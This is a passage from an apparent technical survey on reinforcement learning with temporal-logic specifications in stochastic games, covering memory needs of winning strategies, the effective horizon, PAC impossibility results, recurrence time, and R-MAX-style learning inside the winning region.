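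4. Compute the winning region of this reduced game. If it contains the initial states, return a memoryless winning strategy. Otherwise, report that no optimal winning strategy exists.

For the warehouse without the ramp, the algorithm outputs the wide route, because step 1 leaves the robot no other choice in the corridor. In the game with q₀ and q₁, returning from q₁ is worth about 0.08 and staying is worth 10, so step 3 deletes the return. The agent then can't leave q₁, so the winning region is empty and the algorithm reports that no optimal winning strategy exists.

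Step 3 needs exact values. If two actions tie for the maximum, even a tiny error can eliminate one of them, which may be the only one that lets the agent win. An agent that estimates values from samples can't rule out such errors. Wen's later work on learning, *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (2019), therefore keeps every action whose value is within a small tolerance of the maximum.

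### Infinite memory and no memory

Wen and Topcu write in their abstract that optimal winning strategies may need infinite memory. They state in Theorem 1 that memoryless strategies without randomness "suffice" for being both optimal and almost surely winning. These claims are consistent because the paper defines "suffice" to mean that if some strategy has both properties, then a memoryless one does too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any strategy has both, and in the game with q₀ and q₁ none does.

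The claim about infinite memory goes back to Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. In their example, an agent earns 10 for each step in a state that it must eventually leave, and earns nothing afterwards. No winning strategy is optimal here, even with infinite memory. If the agent leaves with probability one, it gives up some reward, and if it doesn't, it fails its task with positive probability. At γ = 0.9 the supremum is 100, and no winning strategy earns it. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu correctly point out that no finite-memory strategy is optimal, but they wrongly conclude that optimal winning strategies need infinite memory. The accurate version of the claim in the abstract is that some games have no optimal winning strategy.

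Infinite memory does help with other measures of reward. Suppose the agent in the game with q₀ and q₁ wants the highest mean payoff, and stays in q₁ for 1,000 steps on its first visit, 2,000 on its second, 3,000 on its third and so on. It spends about 1,000 steps in q₀ between these visits, so the share of its time spent in q₀ shrinks toward zero. Its mean payoff is therefore 1, the highest possible, even though it visits q₀ infinitely often. With finite memory, a winning strategy spends a fixed positive share of its time in q₀, which keeps its mean payoff below 1. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) finds a similar difference for an agent that also has to learn the model. The agent can reach the optimal mean payoff with probability one if it has infinite memory, but with finite memory it can only come close with high probability.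 *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026), which concerns a target for the discounted sum rather than its expected value, gives evidence of a finite Markov decision process that has an optimal strategy only if infinite memory is allowed.

Theorem 1 also depends on what "optimal" means. Wen and Topcu define a strategy as optimal if it achieves the best value from every starting state, but their proof assumes that it also achieves the best value after every history. This assumption is stronger than the definition when there is an opponent, because after the opponent makes a mistake, the agent can collect less than the best remaining reward and still achieve the best value from the start.

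Suppose a courier must visit a depot infinitely often. From home it can walk to the depot, which earns nothing, or call a driver. The driver either takes the courier to the depot and pays it 1, or pays it 10 and leaves it at home. From the depot the courier always goes home again. At γ = 0.9, the driver minimizes the courier's reward by always taking it to the depot, so calling is optimal, with a value of about 3.32, while walking is worth about 2.69. But a courier that always calls may never reach the depot, because the driver may pay 10 every time. If the courier walks once after each payment of 10 and otherwise calls, it visits the depot infinitely often. Its value at the start is still 3.32, because a driver who pays 10 only increases the courier's reward.

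This strategy has to remember whether the driver has just paid 10, and no winning memoryless strategy does as well. Wen and Topcu's algorithm deletes the walk and reports that there is no solution. That answer is correct under the stricter meaning of "optimal", because walking is never the best action from that point on. Without an opponent, the two meanings agree on every history that can occur, since taking an inferior action with positive probability always lowers the expected reward.

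### Coming close with and without memory

Even when no winning strategy is optimal, an ε-optimal one exists for every ε > 0. The switching strategy from the earlier proof is ε-optimal if it waits more than log(ε(1−γ)/R_max)/log γ steps before switching. In the game with q₀ and q₁, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 65.6, so the agent stays in q₁ for 66 steps and then returns. This is the shortest wait that works, because returning after 65 steps would leave its value about 0.0105 below the supremum.

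An agent without memory can't count to 66. If it is to return at all, it must do so with some fixed probability p at every step. Wen and Topcu show that a memoryless strategy is ε-optimal if, in each of the agent's states, its probability of taking a suboptimal action is at most

p = (1−γ)²ε / (R_max − ε(1−γ)γ).

In this game the formula gives p ≈ 0.0001, so the agent stays in q₁ for about 10,000 steps on average, roughly 150 times as long as the agent that counts. The bound is nearly exact here. The counting agent waits to return until the discounted rewards it gives up are very small, whereas an agent that returns at random may do so at the first step, when it gives up almost 10, so its probability of returning must be extremely low at every step.

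The difference grows as ε shrinks:

| ε | Shortest stay in q₁ with a counter | Shortest average stay without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 steps | about 90 steps |
| 0.1 | 44 steps | about 1,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 66 steps | about 10,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 88 steps | about 100,000 steps |

Each time ε falls by a factor of ten, the agent with a counter stays 22 steps longer, while the agent without memory stays ten times as long.

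Mixing actions in this way works because whether a memoryless strategy wins almost surely depends only on which actions it takes with positive probability. These actions determine the end components that the opponent can reach. The strategy's discounted reward also depends on how often it takes each action. The agent can therefore take a reward-optimal action almost always and take the other actions it needs for winning very rarely.

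Wen and Topcu prove in their Theorem 3 that memoryless ε-optimal winning strategies exist for every ε above zero exactly when some memoryless winning strategy gives positive probability to an optimal action in each of the agent's states.

They also give a game in which it doesn't. The agent must visit a state s₀ infinitely often and a state s₁ only finitely often, and the optimal action in s₀ can lead to s₁. A memoryless strategy that takes this action with any positive probability keeps taking it, so it visits s₁ infinitely often and loses. A memoryless strategy can therefore win only by never taking the action, which lowers its discounted reward by at least 2γ/(1−γ), or 18 at γ = 0.9. An agent with a counter can visit s₁ for a limited time, collect most of the reward and avoid s₁ from then on.

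Büchi conditions don't have this problem, because they never require the agent to visit a state only finitely often. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Wen and Topcu, shows that if a deterministic Büchi automaton expresses the specification and the agent can win, a memoryless ε-optimal winning strategy exists for every ε. Wen gives the proof in her dissertation. After we delete the actions that can leave the winning region, any memoryless strategy that takes all the remaining actions with positive probability wins. Such a strategy has a positive probability of making the same moves as a winning one, so it keeps reaching the goal. It can also take the optimal actions almost all the time, so its loss of reward can be as small as we like.

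Wen also bounds this loss when the agent knows the optimal actions only roughly. Suppose in each of its states the agent has probability at most p of taking an action more than ε′ worse than the best. Then its value is at most pR_max/(1−γ)² + ε′/(1−γ) below the optimum. The first term accounts for the rare bad actions, and the second for small errors the agent may make at every step.

To find a memoryless ε-optimal strategy for a Rabin condition, Wen and Topcu add a coin toss to the game:

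1. Compute the winning region, the best values and the optimal actions as before.
2. Before each of the agent's moves, let chance decide what it may do. With probability p it may take any action that stays in the region, and with probability 1−p only an optimal one.
3. Solve the modified game for almost-sure winning and ignore the rewards. If the agent can win from the initial states, combine its choices after both results of the toss into one memoryless strategy for the original game.
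4. If it can't, use the switching strategy with a counter.

In the game with q₀ and q₁, the agent returns whenever the toss allows it, which has a probability of about 0.0001 per step. The third step needs only an ordinary solver for stochastic Rabin games, because the toss already limits the loss of reward. Wen and Topcu point out that the algorithm may return a strategy with a counter even though a memoryless one exists for the given ε, because the condition it tests covers all ε at once.

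### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is the number of steps after which all remaining discounted rewards together are worth less than ε. It equals log(ε(1−γ)/R_max)/log γ, rounded up, so it depends only on ε, the discount factor γ and the largest reward R_max. With ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, it is 66 steps for γ = 0.9, 917 for γ = 0.99 and about 11,500 for γ = 0.999.

Discounting rewards by γ gives the same expected total reward as leaving them undiscounted and ending the game after each step with probability 1−γ. At γ = 0.9, such a game lasts ten steps on average, and the probability that it lasts beyond step 66 is below 0.001. But an omega-regular liveness requirement can depend entirely on what happens after step 66. Two strategies that agree for the first 66 steps therefore have values within 0.01 of each other, even if one wins and the other loses with probability one.

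For this reason, Wen and Topcu require near-optimal values in later states as well as the initial one. An agent starting in q₀ takes 1,000 steps on average to reach q₁, and the best value it can have at the start is about 0.089. If only the initial state counted and ε were 0.1, every winning strategy would be ε-optimal, including one that always returns from q₁ immediately and never earns any reward. In q₁, however, that strategy's value is 10 below the supremum, so an agent that must be near-optimal there too has to stay for a while.

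(Wen and Topcu put the value of ε above which the reward no longer matters from q₀ at about 0.00027. This counts only the rewards that come after step 100. Roughly one run in ten reaches q₁ sooner, and those runs raise the figure to 0.089.)

Even near-optimality at every state leaves a lot open if the agent has memory, because the definition measures the value of each state with the memory in its initial condition. The following three strategies all have a value of about 9.99 when the agent starts in q₁:

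| What the agent does in q₁ | Average stay in the long run | Average reward per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| stays 66 steps on the first visit, then always returns at once | 0 steps | 0 |
| stays 66 steps on every visit | 66 steps | 0.06 |
| returns with probability 0.0001 at each step | about 10,000 steps | 0.91 |

As in the top row, the switching strategy is 0.01-optimal at the start and never earns anything after its first return. An agent that stays 66 steps on every visit is near-optimal each time it arrives. Just before it returns, it is no longer near-optimal, because its future rewards are worth about 0.08. Only the memoryless strategy is near-optimal at every moment, since its value in q₁ doesn't depend on how long the agent has been there. Wen and Topcu give this as one reason for preferring memoryless strategies. Wen's dissertation requires near-optimality at the states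 that the run visits infinitely often, which rules out a strategy that performs well only at the beginning.

### Rewards that encourage delay

The ramp shortens the robot's wait because the robot earns its reward at the dock, which the rule requires it to visit anyway. In the game with q₀ and q₁, the agent earns its reward away from the goal, and each extra step in q₁ raises its value. It returns to q₀ only because the requirement forces it to, and the requirement sets no deadline. A smaller ε therefore gives a strategy that earns slightly more and returns later.

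Wen measured this effect in a game without chance moves, where two robots take turns on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent's robot must never collide with the other one and must visit either of two opposite corners infinitely often. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the two robots are diagonal to each other. Wen added a counter that forces the robot to visit one of the corners within a fixed number of its own moves, and let it learn its rewards under each limit. The discount factor in her grid experiments was 0.9, so the robot's total discounted reward could be at most 10.

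| Limit on moves between visits | Highest discounted reward learned |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.09 |
| 6 | 8.87 |
| 8 | 9.24 |
| 10 | 9.46 |
| 14 | 9.70 |
| 20 | 9.86 |

All six values fit the formula 10 − 0.9ᵏ/(1−0.9ᵏ), where k is the limit. The robot would earn this much by giving up exactly one reward in every k moves, so it appears to visit a corner as rarely as the limit permits. Longer limits took more computation because the counter multiplies the number of states. Learning took about 10 seconds for a limit of 4 and 276 seconds for a limit of 20.

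The counter turns the liveness requirement into a safety requirement with a deadline, so an optimal winning strategy exists for each limit. A deadline near the effective horizon also reduces the reward very little. By the same formula, the robot would lose less than 0.001 of its reward with a limit of 66 moves. In the game with q₀ and q₁, limiting the agent to 66 steps at a time in q₁ reduces the reward by less than 0.01. A designer who wants regular returns can therefore often add a deadline with little loss of reward, as long as chance can't prevent the agent from meeting it. Much shorter deadlines reduce the reward more. If the agent may stay in q₁ for only ten steps at a time, its best value there falls from a supremum of 10 to about 6.5.

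Replacing discounted reward with average reward doesn't remove the incentive to delay. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives the specification priority over average reward. It covers absolute liveness specifications. If a run satisfies one of these, it still does after we add any finite sequence of steps to its beginning. In the game with q₀ and q₁, an agent that stays n steps on every visit has an average reward of n/(n + 1,001), which also rises with n. The agent must stay about 1,000 steps per visit to earn half the maximum and about 99,000 to earn 99 percent of it.

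## What must be known before learning starts

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the whole game, including its probabilities and rewards. When the dynamics are "unknown", the agent may lack only the rewards, it may know which next states are possible but not how likely they are, or it may not even know which next states are possible. We assume throughout that the agent sees the current state and its labels, and that it knows the specification and the available actions.

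### Four starting points

The minimum transition probability, p_min, is a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. The table shows what an agent can guarantee about the specification if it starts in its winning region.

| What the agent knows beforehand | Promise while it learns | Promise after it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| everything except the rewards | satisfaction with probability one | satisfaction with probability one |
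| the transition graph, but not the probabilities | satisfaction with probability one | satisfaction with probability one |
| p_min, but not the graph | none | with probability at least 1−δ, a strategy that wins almost surely |
| neither the graph nor p_min | none | none after any fixed number of samples |

If only the rewards are unknown, the agent can compute its winning region before its first move and explore inside it. When each transition has a fixed reward, the agent learns that reward by taking the transition once.

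An agent that knows the graph but not the probabilities can guarantee the specification with probability one whenever an agent that knows both can, because almost-sure winning depends only on the graph. It can't guarantee a near-optimal reward with certainty. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* assumes that the agent knows the graph and p_min. The agent uses the graph to satisfy its parity condition with probability one, and p_min to bound the number of samples it needs for a near-optimal mean payoff with high probability. If the samples are unrepresentative, the agent loses some payoff but still satisfies the parity condition. The paper suggests that a designer might know the graph but not the probabilities because the system is underspecified, because someone has already observed what it can do, or because the designer distrusts the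 stated probabilities.

For a Büchi rule, the agent needs only a list of everything each action might do and some transitions that definitely can happen, not the exact graph. Extra transitions in the list can cause errors only about liveness, and the definite transitions let the agent make progress. For the warehouse robot, a floor plan that marks every route near the stairs and a few recorded arrivals at the dock could supply both.

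### Two warehouses that look the same

Suppose the robot knows everything about its warehouse except whether the short route can end in the stairwell. Warehouses A and B differ only in the short route, which always leads to the dock in A but leads to the stairwell with probability 0.01 in B, as before.

No learning strategy can have a positive probability of trying the short route in A and also win almost surely in B. The proof covers strategies that randomize and have unlimited memory:

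1. Suppose that in A, against some pedestrian, the robot has a positive probability of ever taking the short route.
2. Then some finite history h has positive probability in A and ends in the corridor, the robot hasn't taken the short route during h, and it takes that route next with some probability x > 0.
3. The warehouses differ only in what happens on the short route. Against the same pedestrian, h therefore has the same probability in B, and the robot again takes the short route with probability x.
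4. In B, the robot falls with probability at least P(h) · x · 0.01, which is positive. It therefore doesn't win almost surely.

The robot can't learn which warehouse it is in from the other actions, because they have the same results in both. To be certain of obeying its rule, it must avoid the short route even in A, where the route is harmless. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth about 5.26 in A, while the wide route is worth about 0.45 when a pedestrian lingers. The robot therefore can't be both near-optimal in A and certain to obey its rule in B.

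Knowing that p_min is 0.01 doesn't change this, because both warehouses are consistent with that value. A robot that knows nothing about the graph hasn't tested any action, so its first move could be fatal.

The argument applies only if the untested action might take the agent out of its winning region. If the rule tolerated falls and someone always carried the robot back upstairs, the robot could try any action. The robot can also test the route in a simulator, but then its guarantee depends on whether the simulator's transitions are correct.

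### The price of testing

Suppose the robot tests the short route anyway. If the risk of a fall on each trial is p, the robot completes n trials without a fall with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Ruling out a risk of at least 0.01 with 99.9% confidence requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.001, so the robot must complete at least 688 trials without a fall.

If the risk really is 0.01 per trial, the probability of at least one fall during those 688 trials is 99.9%, the same as the confidence of the test. Both equal 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, where p is the threshold risk and n is the number of trials, so the robot can't raise one without raising the other.

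| Risk to rule out with 99.9% confidence | Trials without a fall |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 69,075 |

Passing the test doesn't prove that the route is safe. A robot facing a risk of 0.001 in each trial gets through 688 trials about half the time.

If p_min is known to be 0.01, the same data support a stronger conclusion. The risk must be either zero or at least 0.01, so 688 trials without a fall rule out the transition to the stairwell with 99.9% confidence. The robot still had to risk falling during those trials.

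### Two impossibility results

In much of reinforcement learning theory, the learner can return to the initial state at any time and is judged only on the strategies it produces, so failures during training don't count against it. Two groups showed in 2021 that these conditions aren't enough for a PAC guarantee on most temporal logic requirements.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the learner even more freedom by letting it sample any action in any state without having to get there first. A strategy is ε-optimal if its probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The bound on the number of samples must not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

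A PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of every run determine whether that run satisfies the formula. "Reach the dock within 20 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the dock" and "never enter the stairwell" are not.

The basic counterexample has a starting state g, a goal h and a dead end q. The agent has two actions, left and right, and must eventually reach h. In one environment, left moves the agent from g to h with probability p, and right moves it from g to q with probability p. Otherwise it stays in g. In the other environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. In either environment, the agent can reach h with probability one by always choosing the correct action.

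Suppose the learner takes N samples.

1. With probability at least (1−p)ᴺ, it never sees the agent leave g. Its data are then the same in both environments.
2. Whatever strategy it returns, the agent is equally likely to leave g by the left button in both environments, and that exit leads to h in only one of them. The same is true of the right button. The strategy's success probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to at most 1. If ε is below 1/2, the strategy can't be ε-optimal in both.
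3. So if the learner has seen no exit, it fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one environment. Its overall probability of failure there is at least (1−p)ᴺ/2.
4. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ, so N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p).

For δ = 0.001, this bound is 619 samples if p = 0.01 and about 6.2 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough for all environments.

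To extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary, Yang and Littman's team replaces the three states with chains of states, labeled so that satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. For the robot's rule, the agent would alternate between corridor and dock while it is in g, keep alternating forever after it reaches h, and stay in the stairwell after it reaches q. This works because every formula that isn't finitary can leave the outcome open for any number of steps, in one of two ways. A run can obey a rule like the robot's for that long and still break it later, or it can fail to reach an "eventually" goal for that long and still reach it later.

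A finitary formula avoids the problem because very rare events hardly affect a short run. If the risk of a fall is one in a million per step, a fall changes the outcome of a 1,000-step run with probability at most 0.001, so a learner that needs an accuracy of only 0.01 can ignore it.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on the two-button problem, with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They measured how often each algorithm returned a strategy within 0.1 of the optimum. For each p, this frequency rose from near zero to near one as the number of samples grew, but smaller values of p required more samples. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how likely the learner is to have found such a strategy after a given number of samples.

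*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for safety requirements. The learner outputs a new strategy after every step. With high probability, a PAC algorithm must output at most N strategies that aren't ε-optimal, where N again may not depend on the transition probabilities.

In one example, the agent can stay in one room or move permanently to a second one. In environment 1, the first room is safe, and in the second an accident happens with probability d per step. In environment 2, the risks are swapped. In a third environment, both rooms are safe. A near-optimal strategy for environment 1 stays in the first room forever with high probability, so it almost always leads to an accident in environment 2.

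Suppose a PAC algorithm exists with a failure probability of 0.1. Alur and Bansal's team considers its first 2N+1 strategies and chooses d small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, no accident happens during those steps. In environment 1, the learner then has a probability of at least 0.8 of seeing no accident and producing mostly strategies that are near-optimal there. Without an accident, its data look the same as in the harmless environment, so in the harmless environment it must also produce mostly strategies that are near-optimal for environment 1, with probability at least 0.8. By the same reasoning, it must produce mostly strategies that are near-optimal for environment 2 with probability at least 0.8. But no strategy is near-optimal in both environments, so the two majorities can't occur together and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Since they would have to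 add up to at least 1.6, no such algorithm exists.

Small errors in the probabilities change discounted reward only slightly. If the risk on the short route rises from zero to 0.0001, the route's discounted value at γ = 0.9 falls from about 5.263 to 5.260, but its probability of satisfying the robot's rule falls from one to zero. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if an optimal strategy for a sufficiently accurate model is always near-optimal in the true environment. Discounted reward is robust by this definition, but even simple safety requirements are not.

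### What a known graph changes

Both proofs compare environments with different transition graphs. The left button can lead to h in one environment and only to q in the other. An agent with the correct graph knows which button to press before it takes any samples. In the two-room example, it knows which room an accident can happen in. The impossibility results therefore don't apply to an agent that knows the graph and only has to win almost surely.

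They still apply, in a slightly different form, if the agent has to maximize its chance of success where it can't win almost surely. Suppose either button moves the agent out of g with probability p, but the left one then leads to h nine times out of ten and the right one only once in ten. In a second environment, the buttons again have opposite effects. The two environments now have the same graph, from which the agent can tell only that g lies outside the winning region. The best probability of reaching h is 0.9 in both. The agent must see some exits to find the better button, and an exit takes 1/p attempts on average. By the argument above, no fixed number of samples is enough for ε below 0.4.

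Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, therefore add a time horizon T as a parameter. Their algorithm learns a strategy whose probability of reaching an accepting end component within T steps is close to the best strategy's probability of ever reaching one. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T and the usual quantities. But T has to be long enough for the environment, and in the two-button example the required length depends on p.

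Fu and Topcu also require the learned model to have the same graph as the true one. They argue that the agent has identified the graph once it has visited every state often enough. But the agent can miss a rare transition if the number of visits is chosen without knowing p_min, and Alur and colleagues list a known graph among the assumptions of the result.

### Learning the graph with a known p_min

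If p_min is known, a transition that hasn't occurred in enough trials probably doesn't exist. With n trials of an action, the probability of missing a particular transition is at most (1−p_min)ⁿ. The robot's game has six actions, including the pedestrian's, each with four possible next states, so it has at most 24 transitions. With p_min = 0.01 and 1,004 trials of every action, the probability of missing at least one transition is below 0.001.

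The robot can then compute its winning region from the observed graph. With probability at least 99.9%, the graph is correct and the resulting strategy wins almost surely. If the graph is wrong, the strategy may lose with probability one. More trials make an incorrect graph less likely but can't rule it out.

The weakness of this assumption is that p_min must be a lower bound on the probability of every possible outcome of every action, including faults that nobody has thought of. Suppose the designer assumes 0.01, but a wheel locks on the short route once in a million trips and sends the robot down the stairs. The robot will almost certainly complete all 1,004 trials without falling and conclude that the route is safe. The same problem arises in models that assign each transition an interval of probabilities, because the agent has to know whether an interval includes zero.

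Knowing p_min also gives the learner an upper limit on how long it must watch a strategy to see its long-run behavior. But this limit can be enormous, and two other parameters describe the time scale more directly.

### The recurrence time and ω-PAC

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) introduces the ε-recurrence time. For a Markov chain, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some bottom strongly connected component twice. By then, one can usually tell from the run which states will keep recurring. For a Markov decision process, the ε-recurrence time is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless strategies.

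Let ε = 0.05, and suppose the pedestrian always lingers. On the wide route, the robot must reach the dock twice, which takes 93 steps at the required probability of 0.95. On the short route, the recurring state is the stairwell, and the robot takes about 600 steps to fall with the same probability. The recurrence time is the larger of these two figures. If the risk of a fall were one in a million, the recurrence time would be about 6 million steps.

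When only p_min is known, Perez and colleagues bound the recurrence time by

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. The bound allows for the worst case, in which a run must make |S| unlikely moves in a row to see every state. For the robot, it comes to about 3 billion steps instead of 600.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, adapts R-MAX, an earlier algorithm for learning from rewards. It needs T but not the transition graph. It calls an action in a given state "known" after k trials and works as follows:

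1. Build a model that uses the observed frequencies for known actions. In the model, every other action leads to an imaginary state where the agent has already won.
2. Compute a strategy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification in this model.
3. Follow it for T steps from the initial state and record what happens.
4. Repeat until all actions are known in every state that the strategy can reach within T steps. Then return the strategy.

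The imaginary state makes untested actions attractive, so the agent keeps trying them until it has tried each one k times, enough to bring each estimated probability within ε/(|S|T) of the true one. Over T steps, these errors change the probability of reaching any given outcome by at most ε. Runs that haven't settled by step T add at most 2ε, so the model's success probability for any memoryless strategy is off by at most 3ε. This error can affect both the returned strategy and the best one, so the returned strategy is 6ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ.

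With probability at least 1−2δ, the agent takes at most |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, while following a strategy that isn't 9ε-optimal, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because T depends on the transition probabilities.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap it couldn't escape. Each move took it in one of two directions with probability 0.4 each and failed with probability 0.2. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and the recurrence time was 19 steps. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k, the number of trials of each action in each state, gives about 71 million. The program ran for about 40 minutes. Perez and Somenzi's team saw no run return a suboptimal strategy, although the theory guaranteed only a success probability within 0.3 of the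 optimum.

The second experiment used a chain of eight states. In each state, the agent could move on or try to enter an accepting state, and the chance of success halved from one state to the next. The team ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k and found that a small k was typically enough, so the bounds are very conservative, at least on these examples.

ω-PAC is unsuitable for a robot that must be safe during training, because it treats an untested route past the stairs as certain to succeed and so steers the robot toward it. Its guarantee covers the strategy it returns, not the robot's behavior during training. The algorithm also relies on a reset after every T steps.

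### Expected conditional distance

A slow strategy that no sensible agent would use can still raise the recurrence time. For the robot, the short route raises it from 93 steps to 600, although the robot loses with probability one if it takes that route.

For requirements of the form "eventually reach the target", Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, introduce another parameter, the expected conditional distance. This is the average number of steps that an agent with the best chance of reaching the target takes in the runs that reach it. They give a PAC algorithm for an agent that knows this parameter, and lower bounds showing that the information is necessary.

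In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) extend the distance parameter to games. For each opponent strategy, they consider the agent's replies that have the highest probability of reaching the target. They take the lowest expected number of steps among these replies, again counting only runs that reach the target. The distance is the largest such number over all opponent strategies.

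If the robot only has to reach the dock once, its distance from the corridor is 20 steps. The worst pedestrian always lingers, and the robot's best reply is to take the wide route, which needs ten attempts of two steps each. The short route is faster but reaches the dock with probability only 0.99, so it isn't a best reply. The general bound from p_min, (1/p_min)^|S|, is 100 million steps.

The definition of distance has to include the opponent's bad strategies. Consider a game in which the agent can either end play at once and reach the target with probability 0.9, or hand the move to the opponent. The opponent can then end the game, in which case the agent reaches the target with probability 0.8, or stall, which lets the agent reach the target with probability 0.001 per step. Stalling is a mistake in the long run, because the agent then succeeds with probability one. In a game limited to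 100 steps, however, stalling looks excellent for the opponent, since the agent succeeds less than 10 percent of the time. Asadi and Chatterjee's team's definition gives a distance of 1,001 here, while five others they considered give at most 2, so a learner relying on those five would choose far too short a horizon.

If the distance is at most L, cutting the game off after 2(L+1)/ε steps changes its value by at most ε/2. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average. The players can then learn the shorter game, for which PAC algorithms exist. The resulting bound on the number of samples grows as L⁷ and as 1/ε¹⁰, so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about ten billion. The result also covers only reaching a target once, whereas the robot must keep returning to its dock forever.

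Both players must cooperate during training. Suppose the pedestrian always steps aside while the robot learns, but lingers once the robot is deployed. The robot will never have observed what happens when he lingers. An adversary can therefore withhold the data the robot needs, however many samples the robot takes. Asadi and colleagues give a similar example, in which the opponent always ends the training games with a move it would never make in a real game. In their method, each player explores with its own algorithm, sees the state only on its own turn, and doesn't see the other's actions. Earlier PAC methods for these games relied on shared information and a common algorithm.

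If the transition graph includes the pedestrian's moves, the robot can plan for lingering and avoid breaking its rule, even if it has never seen a pedestrian linger.

### Learning without any of these parameters

An agent that knows neither the graph nor a suitable parameter can still aim for strategies whose success probability approaches the best possible as the number of samples grows without bound. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm achieves this for all LTL specifications.

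For reachability, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm that converges to an optimal strategy. The algorithm replaces unknown parameters, such as p_min, with guesses and refines them over successive rounds. Once the guess for p_min is below the true value, a PAC analysis that uses it as a lower bound becomes valid. The agent can't detect when this happens, so it can't guarantee after any given round that its strategy is near-optimal.

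Convergence of this kind also requires unlimited training. To rule out ever smaller risks, the robot would have to keep testing the short route, and someone would have to carry it back upstairs each time it fell. In warehouse B, it would fall about once in every hundred tests.

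## Learning a model inside the winning region

An agent that knows the transition graph can obey its specification from the first step, so it needs experience only to learn which permitted actions earn the most reward. Wen and Topcu based a learning algorithm on this idea in their 2016 paper on PAC learning in stochastic games. Wen's dissertation gives an extended version with full proofs, and Wen and Topcu published a journal article in 2022, *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Adversarial Environments With Temporal Logic Specifications*. To their knowledge, theirs was the first PAC result for stochastic games in which the reward and the temporal logic requirement are independent.

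The algorithm makes these assumptions:

- Both players see the state, every action that either of them takes, and every reward.
- The agent knows exactly which next states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities.
- The agent doesn't know the rewards, but it knows that they lie between 0 and some number R_max.
- A deterministic Büchi automaton expresses the specification, and the game starts in the winning region.

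### Removing the losing actions

Before its first move, the agent builds the product game, computes the winning region and deletes every action that could lead out of that region. In the warehouse with the ramp, it deletes the short route. Three states remain (corridor, aisle and dock), with five actions: the wide route, the ramp, the pedestrian's two choices, and driving out of the dock. Wen proves that the smaller game has the same almost-surely winning strategies as the original, so the agent can learn only there without losing any of them.

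Fu and Topcu's earlier method for Markov decision processes uses samples to estimate how likely a strategy is to satisfy the specification. Here the agent determines this from the graph and uses samples only to estimate the reward. The bound on the number of samples therefore contains neither p_min nor a recurrence time. The impossibility results for temporal logic don't apply, because small changes in the transition probabilities change the discounted reward only slightly.

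### Optimism about untested actions

The learning part comes from R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, designed for zero-sum stochastic games. R-MAX divides the pairs of a state and an action into known and unknown ones. All pairs start as unknown, and a pair becomes known after K trials. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Build a model of the game. Known pairs have the probabilities and rewards that the agent has observed, and unknown pairs have the highest value possible.
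2. Compute the strategy with the highest value in this model against the worst opponent.
3. Follow this strategy and record what happens after each action of either player.
4. When a pair becomes known, update the model and go back to step 2.

Brafman and Tennenholtz let every unknown state-action pair lead to a fictitious state that gives reward R_max at every step forever. This would cause problems with a Büchi condition because the fictitious state doesn't exist in the true graph. Wen's model keeps the true next states of an unknown pair and makes them equally likely, so its graph is the same as the true graph at every stage of learning. It gives the action itself a reward of R_max/(1−γ), the discounted total from receiving R_max at every step forever. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, this reward is 10.

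An action with only one possible next state becomes known after a single trial. In the warehouse, turning onto the wide route and driving out of the dock are both actions of this kind. The robot still needs to try the ramp K times and to see the pedestrian step aside K times and linger K times, and it can't make the pedestrian do either.

### How many trials

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. After n independent trials, the two differ by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²).

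Suppose that an action has three possible next states, that the agent wants each of the three probabilities to within 0.05, and that it accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.01. Any of the three estimates can fail, so n has to satisfy

3 × 2exp(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.01.

This gives n ≥ ln(600)/0.005 ≈ 1,279.4, so the agent needs 1,280 trials. The number grows with the square of the accuracy:

| Largest error in each probability | Trials of the action |
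|---|---|
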